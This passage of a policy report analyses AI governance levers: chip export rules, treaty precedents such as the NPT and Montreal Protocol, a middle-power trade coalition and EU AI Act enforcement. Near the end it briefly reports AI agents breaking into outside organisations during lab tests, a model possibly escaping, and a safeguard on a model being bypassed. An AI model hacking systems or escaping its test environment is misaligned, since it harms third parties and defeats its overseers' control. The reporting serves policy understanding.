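| Gulf deals | Security, reporting and investment | Preventing diversion and gaining business |
| AI export programme | Buying American packages | Commercial loyalty |
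| November 2026 rule | Checks on customers and their owners | Preventing Chinese use of American chips |

None of these policies makes access depend on whether the importing country tests models for dangerous abilities or can stop an unsafe training run. The November rule mentions weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but its purpose is to keep the means of developing them from rival states. Under the rule, an American company could train the same system in Singapore without meeting any safety condition.

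The policies still provide practical experience for an agreement like Belfield's, because exporters are learning to trace customers, count computing power across several sites and supervise chips after delivery. Governments could later attach safety rules to the same licences.

### No reward for the exporter

Access to chips gives an agreement leverage over importers such as Malaysia or Saudi Arabia, but almost none over the United States, whose own companies design the chips. The other suppliers could in theory refuse to manufacture those designs, but Belfield points out that the East Asian suppliers rely on American protection against China and doubts that they could replace that protection.

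The state that exports the chips and hosts the leading developers would have to accept the rules too, because otherwise the agreement would mainly regulate countries that train no frontier models. Belfield proposes that governments start with domestic law, allowing a company to gather enough chips for a frontier training run only if it accepts oversight. If the United States adopted such a law and let the international agency check compliance, American developers would have to meet the same requirements as foreign ones.

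China is in a different position because it still has a use for American chips. If the United States offered them in return for verified limits on dangerous development, the reward might be large enough to matter. But the United States has begun to relax its controls on China without asking for such limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced a presumption against certain sales to China with case-by-case decisions.

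The conditions in the Federal Register require suppliers to screen customers, to sell fewer than half as many of each product to China and Macau as to American customers, and to show that these sales would not delay American orders. Trump had announced the month before that the government would take 25 percent of the proceeds from one such chip, Nvidia's H200. Every chip that China can buy commercially reduces what it would gain by accepting safety rules.

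### How the reward loses value

Chinese production would weaken the bargain even if the United States kept its controls tight. O'Keefe warned that Chips for Peace would suffer badly if China built an independent chip industry and did not join. In 2024 Belfield thought such an industry was years, if not decades, away. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, a small number compared with Nvidia's sales. Huawei's output has probably grown since then.

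China has also shown that it may decline the reward. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A government willing to accept slower progress for independence would value access less than its companies do. However, the November 2026 rule tightened checks on foreign factories that make advanced chips for designers in restricted countries, which suggests that American officials still expect Chinese designers to seek production abroad.

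Evasion has a similar effect, because a state that can obtain chips illegally gives up less by refusing the rules. Belfield described smuggling in 2024 as relatively small. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The bureau later added licences for five more countries, which implies that the problem continued.

The November rule may close part of the gap, but its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. A successful court challenge could reopen the route through foreign data centres.

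Open-weight models, which anyone can download, reduce the need to train a model. The Diffusion Rule exempted them from its controls on model weights, along with closed models less powerful than the best open one. The rule would therefore have covered less with each improvement in open models. The November 2026 rule removed the controls on model weights entirely, according to Holland & Knight.

Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open models, and WAICO plans to support open-source AI. A country without licensed chips could use such a model on older hardware, although it would need many more chips to serve millions of people. Beijing reportedly plans to limit foreign access to China's leading models, which would make American chips and models more valuable again.

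### The nuclear bargain

The NPT is the best-known example of technology in return for safeguards. Under Article IV, members have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and those able to help others obtain it should do so. Article III allows members to export nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards. As part of the same bargain, Article VI requires all members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

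The offer has influenced importers. South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975, while Canada was negotiating to sell it a reactor and the American government was considering a loan for another. Both suppliers wanted South Korea to ratify first. South Korea then gave up plans to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium.

India shows how the bargain can fail. It made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. In 2008, however, the group exempted India at the request of the United States, the largest supplier, which wanted a closer partnership with India. Although India had refused to join the NPT, it thus gained much of the trade that the treaty was supposed to reserve for its members.

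Many states without nuclear weapons also complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the treaty. The five nuclear powers it recognises still have their arsenals more than fifty years after it took effect, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The nuclear powers reply that Article VI requires negotiations without setting a deadline, and that stockpiles are far smaller than in the 1980s.

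Belfield expects the same objection to a Secure Chips Agreement, since it could divide the world into states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not. Large buyers such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent the limits most. AI chips also have far more everyday uses than highly enriched uranium, as O'Keefe notes, so refusing to supply them could hold back hospitals and businesses that have nothing to do with frontier models. The exporting state could partly answer the objection by accepting the same inspections of its own developers, but current American chip policy has no counterpart to Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

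## Trade penalties by states that host no leading developer

Offering chips in return for safety rules puts little pressure on the United States, whose companies design the chips. States that host no leading developer could instead restrict trade with any country that stays outside an AI agreement, including either host state. Treaty lawyers call such restrictions non-party measures. They raise P, the penalty for staying out, in the joining condition R + A + P ≥ C.

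*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a note on the proposed plastics treaty, says these measures are meant to encourage outsiders to join and to prevent free riding. Nordhaus's climate tariffs have the same aims, but environmental and arms treaties have mostly banned or licensed trade in particular goods.

### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

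The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It took effect in January 1989. Members then had one year to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*. A 1990 amendment required all members to stop exporting these chemicals to non-members from 1993.

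Members also agreed to list products that contained the chemicals, such as car air conditioners, and to ban imports of those products. They considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. An AI coalition would have a similar problem, because it could block access to a foreign model, but customs officers could hardly tell whether a company had used that model to design an imported car.

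A non-member could escape the bans by following the treaty's limits and reporting its data. In the later text published by UNEP, a state also counts as a non-member for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted, so a member that did not accept new limits could lose trade too. An AI agreement could use the same exemption for non-members that comply, which would let Taiwan follow the rules and avoid the penalties without becoming a party.

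Forty-six governments signed the Montreal Protocol. In the late 1990s an OECD study counted 163 ratifications, and there are now 198, including every UN member. It is hard to say how much the trade bans contributed. Brack, in a study of trade and the protocol, found that the negotiators disagreed about the bans' purpose. Some thought the bans were mainly meant to increase participation, while others saw increased participation as a side effect of stopping CFC factories from moving to countries outside the treaty.

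China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer members had agreed to pay developing countries' costs of switching to other chemicals. Both also faced the approaching export ban, so either the funding or the ban could explain the timing. The bans are more likely to have put pressure on South Korea, a large exporter of electronics and appliances that joined in 1992.

The United States, one of the largest CFC producers, did not need the threat of trade bans to join the Montreal Protocol. It had pushed for the treaty and ratified it in 1988. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, had supported international limits since 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. The protocol therefore shows that trade bans can help bring the remaining states into a treaty, but it offers little evidence that smaller states can use them to coerce the leading producer.

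### The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade limits

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules according to the risk they pose. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, set out what members may sell to states outside it:

| Schedule | Example | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin | Banned |
| 2: some peaceful use | Thiodiglycol, for dyeing textiles | Banned since 29 April 2000 |
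| 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene, for making plastics | Allowed if the recipient state certifies the use and the final user |

The convention had 87 parties when it took effect in 1997 and now has 193. Rautenbach and Kumar, who work for the organisation that runs it, credit the trade limits with promoting universal membership, but they do not separate this effect from that of the general wish to ban chemical weapons. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have not joined despite the limits, and Syria joined in 2013 only under threat of American military strikes.

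The United States offers the best evidence that the limits can influence a powerful state. According to the Congressional Record (1997), senators heard the day before their April 1997 vote that staying out of the treaty could cost the American chemical industry about $600 million a year. The heads of 53 chemical companies had warned that the country's reputation as a supplier was at risk. The loss would have been about 1 percent of the industry's $60 billion in exports, but it would have fallen on companies that knew how to lobby. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed.

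The United States also gave up little by joining, because Congress had ordered in 1985 that most of the American stockpile be destroyed. Chemical companies could support the treaty without giving up any business they wanted to keep. By contrast, an AI developer that lost its European customers would want them back, but could regain them only if its government stopped the company's most valuable research. The company might lobby for retaliation instead.

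### How the middle-power proposal would work

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a binding agreement that middle powers could start without either host state. The paper argues that middle powers cannot win a race to superintelligence and individually have little influence over it. A middle power could ally itself with one host state, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", but it would have to hope that that state kept control of the technology and then respected its independence.

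The agreement is designed to bring states into a separate system of limits and inspections. For that system, its drafters suggest using Articles IV to IX of another agreement, by Scher and colleagues, but the middle powers would start without the United States and China and try to pressure them into joining.

The proposal has five main parts:

1. **Activation.** The agreement takes effect once its signatories have at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population.
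2. **Trade limits.** Members control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members.
3. **Red lines.** The agreement lists kinds of dangerous AI research in advance and attaches a penalty to each.
4. **Joint escalation.** When an outsider crosses a red line, all members impose the penalty together. Penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
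5. **Self-defence.** Members treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and claim a right to use force before the harm occurs.

Suppose one of the agreement's red lines covered AI systems that could do most AI research without human help, and an American company began to build such a system. The agreement would already specify the penalty, and every member would apply it at the same time, so Japan would not have to decide alone whether to punish the United States. Agreeing on a joint penalty in advance would make the threat more predictable and spread any American retaliation across the group.

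The activation rule also protects early signatories. If Canada signed first, it would not have to restrict trade until the coalition was large enough to have some influence, so it could show support without provoking the host states on its own.

The drafters expect membership to become more attractive as the coalition grows, because outsiders would lose access to more markets and suppliers. Eventually one host state might join to weaken the other, which would then face isolation. The coalition could also make it less dangerous for a host state to join first by slowing its rival's AI projects.

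The drafters recognise that timing is a serious weakness. A government that believed it was close to superintelligence might accept huge temporary losses for a chance at permanent dominance. Because the harshest penalties apply to the most dangerous research, the coalition would use them when a host state was least likely to give way. Earlier penalties would be more likely to work, but governments would have to impose them before the danger was obvious to voters.

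### Meeting the 20 percent threshold

A coalition of the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada would easily meet the economic condition but not the population condition. The table uses rounded 2025 estimates of GDP at market exchange rates from the International Monetary Fund and of population from the United Nations:

| Coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
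| EU, Britain, Japan and Canada | 27% | 8% | No |
| The same, with South Korea, Australia, Norway and Switzerland | 31% | 9% | No |
| The original four, with Indonesia and Brazil | 30% | 14% | No |
| The original four, with Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Nigeria | 31% | 20.3% | Yes, just |
| The original four, with India | 31% | 26% | Yes |
| EU and India alone | 22% | 23% | Yes |

Twenty percent of the world's population is about 1.65 billion people. The original four members have about 680 million, so they need about 960 million more. Adding more rich countries would barely narrow that gap, and apart from China, only India could fill it alone.

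The states likely to join already have ties to the host states' coalitions: India to Pax Silica, and Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan to the World AI Cooperation Organization. None of these ties legally prevents them from joining, but India opposes freezing the technology gap and would probably want a large share of AI's benefits in return for helping to stop the leaders.

The United States and China together have about 43 percent of world GDP and 21 percent of world population. The other countries could meet both conditions for the agreement's entry into force without them, so neither host state can block it.

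However, the threshold does not measure control over the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have about 7 percent of world GDP and less than 3 percent of world population. The EU and India could bring the agreement into force without Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. A coalition could therefore meet the threshold and still be unable to stop the supply of advanced chips. Drafters could fix this by also requiring certain suppliers to ratify, but each would then gain a veto.

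### How much pressure the suppliers could apply

The coalition's most powerful suppliers would be TSMC, South Korea's memory makers and ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the American technology industry also buys optics, measuring equipment, wafers and chemicals from Europe, Japan and South Korea.

These suppliers could hurt a host state at different speeds. If TSMC stopped shipping, American companies would run short of new AI chips within months. If ASML stopped selling machines, existing factories could keep working, although the loss of maintenance and spare parts would eventually reduce their output. Neither step would disable the chips already in data centres, and a government close to finishing a dangerous system might have enough of them to complete it.

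The United States also has some alternatives. TSMC makes advanced chips in Arizona, Intel has its own factories, and the American company Micron makes high-bandwidth memory, though they could not quickly replace all the lost supply. In an emergency, the US government could also take control of factories on American soil, including those in San Diego where ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines.

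The export ban would put less additional pressure on China because it already can't buy ASML's most advanced machines. China still imports older machines, materials and components. According to *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026), Germany and South Korea purified about 69 percent of the silicon for China. Even so, the ban might slow American development much more than Chinese development. Washington would then see the coalition as helping its rival and have less reason to join.

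The coalition could also use its markets to apply pressure. Four members with 27 percent of world GDP could deprive American developers of many customers, which would matter to companies with expensive data centres to pay for. European public authorities alone spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, according to Brookings, although only a small part of that goes on AI. An import ban would also hurt members, because their own companies would lose access to the best models, so threatening a ban would be less credible than threatening a tariff.

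Supply-chain pressure can work against a large economy. In October 2025 China announced tighter controls on rare-earth exports. Within weeks it agreed to suspend them, and the United States paused for a year a rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. China controlled something American factories needed immediately and could withstand American retaliation. A coalition of middle powers might also control such a supply but be unable to withstand the retaliation.

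In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company based in the Netherlands. China retaliated by blocking exports of the company's chips from Chinese factories, and European carmakers soon faced shortages. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

Export limits can also push buyers to replace their suppliers. Liu describes how Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea led South Korea to develop its own producers. A threat to restrict exports to the United States could similarly increase American spending on domestic chip factories, and each new factory would weaken the next threat.

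### Dependence, retaliation and defection

Like the East Asian chip suppliers, many European governments rely on the United States for defence, including weapons and intelligence. Taiwan would have the most to lose, and could hardly impose an embargo on its main protector unless it believed superintelligence was the greater danger.

Middle powers also depend on American computing. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, according to Brookings. Mistral relies on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for money and customers. Liu points out that the American CLOUD Act can apply to data held outside the United States if an American company owns the servers.

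The United States has already shown that it can interrupt access to models. In June 2026 a US export-control order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Brookings presents the case as a warning about dependence, but it also shows that cutting off foreign users can be expensive for American companies.

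Brookings expects even a cautious middle-power partnership to provoke an American reaction. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, pressure security partners or impose semiconductor tariffs on national security grounds. A coalition that openly tried to stop American AI development should expect stronger measures. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* warns that the United States and China already risk a cycle of export controls and retaliation, and an embargo by middle powers would bring a third party into it.

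Joint escalation would spread the damage among members only if the United States punished them all equally, and it would have good reason to single some out. For example, it could offer Japan a tariff exemption for leaving the agreement while threatening South Korea's supply of American chips.

An illustrative calculation shows why a government might be tempted to leave the coalition. Suppose stopping superintelligence is worth 20 to the government, and it loses 5 from reduced trade and retaliation by staying. If its membership raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, the expected benefit of staying is only 2, so it would leave unless the other members could impose a penalty of more than 3. If its membership raises the chance by 30 points, the expected benefit is 6, and it would stay without a penalty.

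By this logic, the Netherlands has more reason than Canada to stay, since the coalition needs ASML. But the United States would also offer the Netherlands the most to leave. The proposal suggests very heavy penalties for defectors, which might hold the group together but could also discourage governments from joining.

Western governments had a similar problem with CoCom, the committee through which they limited exports to communist countries during the Cold War. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) concludes that as the group expanded, enforcement weakened and members had more reason to defect, and that the Soviet Union still obtained important technologies. In the 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, with control systems from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. The larger membership that a middle-power coalition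 would need to reach 20 percent of the world's population could therefore make its export controls harder to enforce. The coalition would also lack the American leadership that CoCom had.

### Whether trade law would allow the penalties

The United States, China and nearly all possible coalition members belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its rules on goods generally require each member to treat all other members equally and forbid most bans on imports and exports. Separate rules cover services such as access to an AI model, and some of a government's duties under them depend on which markets it has promised to open. A ban on trade with the United States and China would probably break some of these rules unless an exception applied.

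One exception covers measures necessary to protect human life or health. A government using it must not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism as safety. In a dispute over shrimp imports, the WTO's appeal judges accepted in 2001 that the United States could require exporting countries to protect sea turtles, after it had changed its rules to allow different methods of protection. An AI coalition would have a stronger defence if, like the Montreal Protocol, it exempted non-members that followed comparable safety rules. A broad embargo on food or clothing would be much harder to connect to AI safety.

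The security exception allows governments to protect their essential interests in war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel said governments have wide freedom to define those interests, but judges can check whether an emergency exists. In 2022 a panel rejected the American security defence of steel tariffs because it found no emergency serious enough. The coalition would therefore have a stronger case after a specific, well-documented breach of a red line than when its general trade limits began.

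The older treaties do not settle the question. No government brought a formal trade dispute over the Montreal Protocol's ban. Rautenbach and Kumar note that the Chemical Weapons Convention promotes free trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes, but this mainly protects trade among its members.

China could obtain a final WTO ruling against the EU, Britain, Japan or Canada more easily than the United States could. The United States has blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeal court, which has not been able to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave it unresolved. China and the other four have agreed on a substitute procedure, but the United States has not joined it. In practice, both China and the United States would probably retaliate without waiting for a ruling.

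Legality also affects how much support a coalition receives. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argues that the multilateral export-control groups gain legitimacy from rules that do not target particular countries. The middle-power proposal formally follows this principle because its red lines apply to every country. But only two countries are likely to cross them soon, so the host states would still see the rules as directed at them.

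### Whether Article 51 would allow force

The self-defence claim is legally much weaker. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The United States and China can each veto Security Council authorisation, so the coalition could not expect to get it.

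Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may use force to defend itself against an attack that is clearly about to happen. The usual test comes from an 1837 dispute over the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed on the American side of the Niagara River. The American secretary of state later argued that the need for self-defence must be instant and overwhelming, leaving no other choice and no time for deliberation.

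Training a dangerous AI system would rarely meet that test. The developer might have no intention of attacking anyone, experts might disagree about whether it would lose control of the system, and the harm might be months away. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel expected to contribute to a weapon. Although a reactor differs from an AI data centre, an attack on either would use force against a capability that might later become dangerous.

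The coalition's members could not solve this by declaring in their treaty that AI research amounts to an armed attack. A treaty cannot impose duties on states that have not accepted it, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over other agreements. MIRI's earlier treaty draft has the same problem. Its *Article XII* cites Article 51 of the Charter and claims that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because of how quickly superintelligence could develop and how much harm it could do. That is an argument for changing the law, and few governments have accepted it.

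The military threat would also lack credibility, because both host states have nuclear weapons and an attack on a data centre could start the kind of war the coalition wanted to avoid. The threat might be credible only in a crisis that made members fear superintelligence more than nuclear retaliation.

### Other strategies for middle powers

In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, Davidson recommends that middle powers help the United States compete with China in return for guaranteed access to the best American AI. They should build data centres for American developers, invest in those companies and support American foreign policy. If the United States refused them access, he argues, they should be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead.

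This plan uses the same suppliers as the trade-penalty proposal, which is meant to stop the development of superintelligence. Davidson instead wants to keep middle powers rich and independent while superintelligence develops. The threat he proposes, to turn to China, might secure a better deal from Washington, but it would also increase competition between the host states. In the version Forethought published, he suggests switches that would let allies disable American data centres if the United States broke its promise of access. The United States would have to accept those switches before it became too powerful to need its allies.

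AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes how a host state might offer AI in return for minerals or manufacturing and require the buyer to exclude the host's rival. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI", meaning enough national influence over the technology to use it in the country's own interests. It also describes an option in which a middle power could commit fully to one host state in return for guaranteed access and lower costs. The middle power would then give up the bargaining power that comes from having another supplier or its own speciality.

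Proposals for smaller technical partnerships aim to preserve that bargaining power. Liu favours groups of countries that each contribute different parts of a product. For example, French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies supply wafers, lasers and other components for chips that communicate with light. Because each country depends on the others, none could easily cut the rest off. Brookings proposes a larger partnership between Europe, Japan and South Korea, focused on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and factories. Governments would guarantee purchases from one another's companies, and members would get access to shared computing and models in proportion to their contributions.

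Brookings rejects using chip suppliers to threaten the United States, because that would provoke the confrontation the partnership is meant to avoid. Liu is more willing to describe ASML's position as a weapon but prefers to turn such advantages into mutual dependence. Neither plan would stop a dangerous training run, but both could strengthen a later coalition, because governments with other suppliers would have less to lose from American retaliation.

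Other governments may prefer to keep ties to both host states. The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* describes middle powers working with whichever country suits them on a given issue while building separate channels to reduce their dependence. This approach is easier for a mineral exporter such as Kazakhstan than for Japan, which relies on one host state for protection against the other. It also conflicts with joining a trade coalition that would require members to penalise both host states.

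These disagreements reflect different views of the danger and of what middle powers can achieve. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* calls the idea that middle powers can substantially influence American and Chinese frontier development "untenable". He wants safety campaigners to help these countries prepare for misuse and economic disruption. Yet he accepts that middle powers have some means of slowing progress. In *The Awareness Gap*, he warns that countries likely to lose from AI may be tempted to disrupt its long and vulnerable supply chain.

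NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that middle powers must build international safety frameworks because the states that host leading developers have put their own interests first. It proposes that middle powers work closely with Silicon Valley, whereas the trade-penalty proposal would cut American developers off from members' chips and markets.

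Davidson also thinks middle powers should demand a pause if the United States appears close to total dominance. He warns that the US government may refuse, since it would lose a lot by pausing if it thought it could keep its AI under control.

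## Regional rules that reach developers and powers outside the region

States that want to avoid a trade war with the United States or China can still influence AI developed there in two ways that don't require the host country to join their agreement. They can set rules for every developer that sells in their region, as the EU does with its AI Act. They can also make a treaty among themselves and ask outside powers to sign a short protocol promising to respect it, as five regions have done with nuclear weapons.

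### When the AI Act covers a foreign developer

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The company's location makes no difference, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*. A Californian developer must comply if it sells a French bank access to its model, but not if it sells only in the United States and Japan. Developers from outside the EU must normally also appoint a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact.

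A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The European Commission uses training compute as a rough test, and the duties increase with it:

| Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>23</sup> operations, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content |
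| Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The same, and also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure |

Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's examples include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

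The threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model, but DeepSeek-V3 still falls below it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

A developer that learns a model will cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training has not ended. It does not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

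### Who signed the code of practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. Independent experts wrote a more detailed voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Kroet (2025) counted 26 early signatories. The main developers' positions come from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and a reference article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*:

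| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Had not signed | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

Meta refused to sign the code, saying it would restrict innovation. The Act still applies to Meta, which must show compliance in some other way. The same is true of the Chinese companies if they place models on the EU market.

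The code is detailed but has limited legal force. Schwab and colleagues point out that following it does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Only official European technical standards can do that, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. A recent amendment to the Act also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to every developer, so the most detailed rules apply only to companies that volunteered for them.

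### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, interview staff, evaluate models and require a developer to reduce risks. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

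An industry executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year, and considers an order to stop using a system the greater threat. This is plausible for a developer with many European customers, but such an order is a weaker threat to one that releases its model as a free download. The Commission could tell websites to remove the model, but copies would remain on users' computers. It might also struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no European assets.

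The AI Office first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. One set went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

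In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty by then (Hardwareluxx, *Hugging-Face-Hack*).

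The office has limited staff for this work. Agence Europe reported before enforcement began that 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, and KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported that the office was adding 38 people. The Commission is also building secure facilities where it can test advanced models itself.

### What the AI Act leaves out

The Act does not cover a model that its developer never places on the EU market. It also exempts research, testing and development before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. The October investigation depends partly on where that exemption ends, because the incidents happened during testing.

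A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official cited the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example. Some lawyers disagree. The Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it for distribution or use, and a developer whose agent escapes has not supplied it to anyone. The Commission might do better to argue that a test with access to the live internet takes place in real-world conditions.

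The Act also leaves a gap for internal use. If a company used a model only to help its own researchers, without affecting anyone's rights in the EU or providing a service to others, the Act would generally not count the model as on the market. The company could keep its most capable model for itself and sell Europeans a weaker one.

The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Supporters of a treaty between the host states worry most about a government racing to build a dangerous system for its own use. EU market law therefore cannot stop the kind of project they fear, and a Commission threat to close the European market would not help because such a project does not need European customers.

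### Whether companies change their models worldwide

Supporters of EU regulation often hope for a "Brussels effect", in which companies follow European rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper to make than several. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views on whether this will happen with AI.

On one view, attributed to Christoph (2026), a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the documents that EU law requires. Most of the expense is in building the model, so separate paperwork adds little cost. Privacy law, by contrast, required companies to rebuild the systems that stored and processed data, and they then had little reason to maintain a weaker version elsewhere. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models if the EU's safety rules eventually require changes to the model itself.

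Iradukunda (2025) argues that the code of practice already affects developers' conduct outside Europe, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate European version would be expensive. But several signatories had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish their own risk thresholds. If the code mostly describes what they already do, their worldwide compliance is weak evidence of European influence.

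Earlier disputes, mostly under other laws, show companies responding in different ways:

- **Withholding a model.** In 2024 Meta kept its first Llama models able to process images from companies based in the EU, and it did so again with Llama 4 in 2025. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation, but its main dispute at the time concerned privacy law.
- **Changing a product worldwide.** OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from the Italian privacy regulator. During that time it gave users everywhere a way to keep their conversations out of training, although the order may not have been the only reason.
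- **Combining worldwide and local changes.** In January 2026, after people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of real people, X blocked some edits for all users and others only where the images were illegal. Several governments had objected, so the EU was not the only source of pressure.

These companies changed licences, settings and filters. None of the cases shows a developer training its model differently because of European law. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk may have led some companies to do so, but there is little public evidence of it.

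### The American response

In 2025, the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code of practice. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American technology companies. The threat covered more than the AI Act, but it showed how Washington might retaliate if the Commission imposed a large fine on an American developer.

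*The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), written for the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the Act burdens American companies most and could weaken them in competition with China. American companies bear most of the cost because they are the leading suppliers to the EU, but a Chinese company selling the same kind of model there has the same duties. Nagrath's argument would be stronger if the Commission enforced those duties mainly against companies with European offices and assets.

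The Trump administration prefers voluntary rules at home. In September 2026, it signed an accord with leading AI companies. *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (Euronews, 2026) contrasts the accord with the European approach.

In June 2026, the American government saw a threat to national security and gave Anthropic an order that interrupted access to two of its models. Anthropic understood the reason to be that someone had found a way around a safeguard on one of them, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. European users lost the models for about three weeks.

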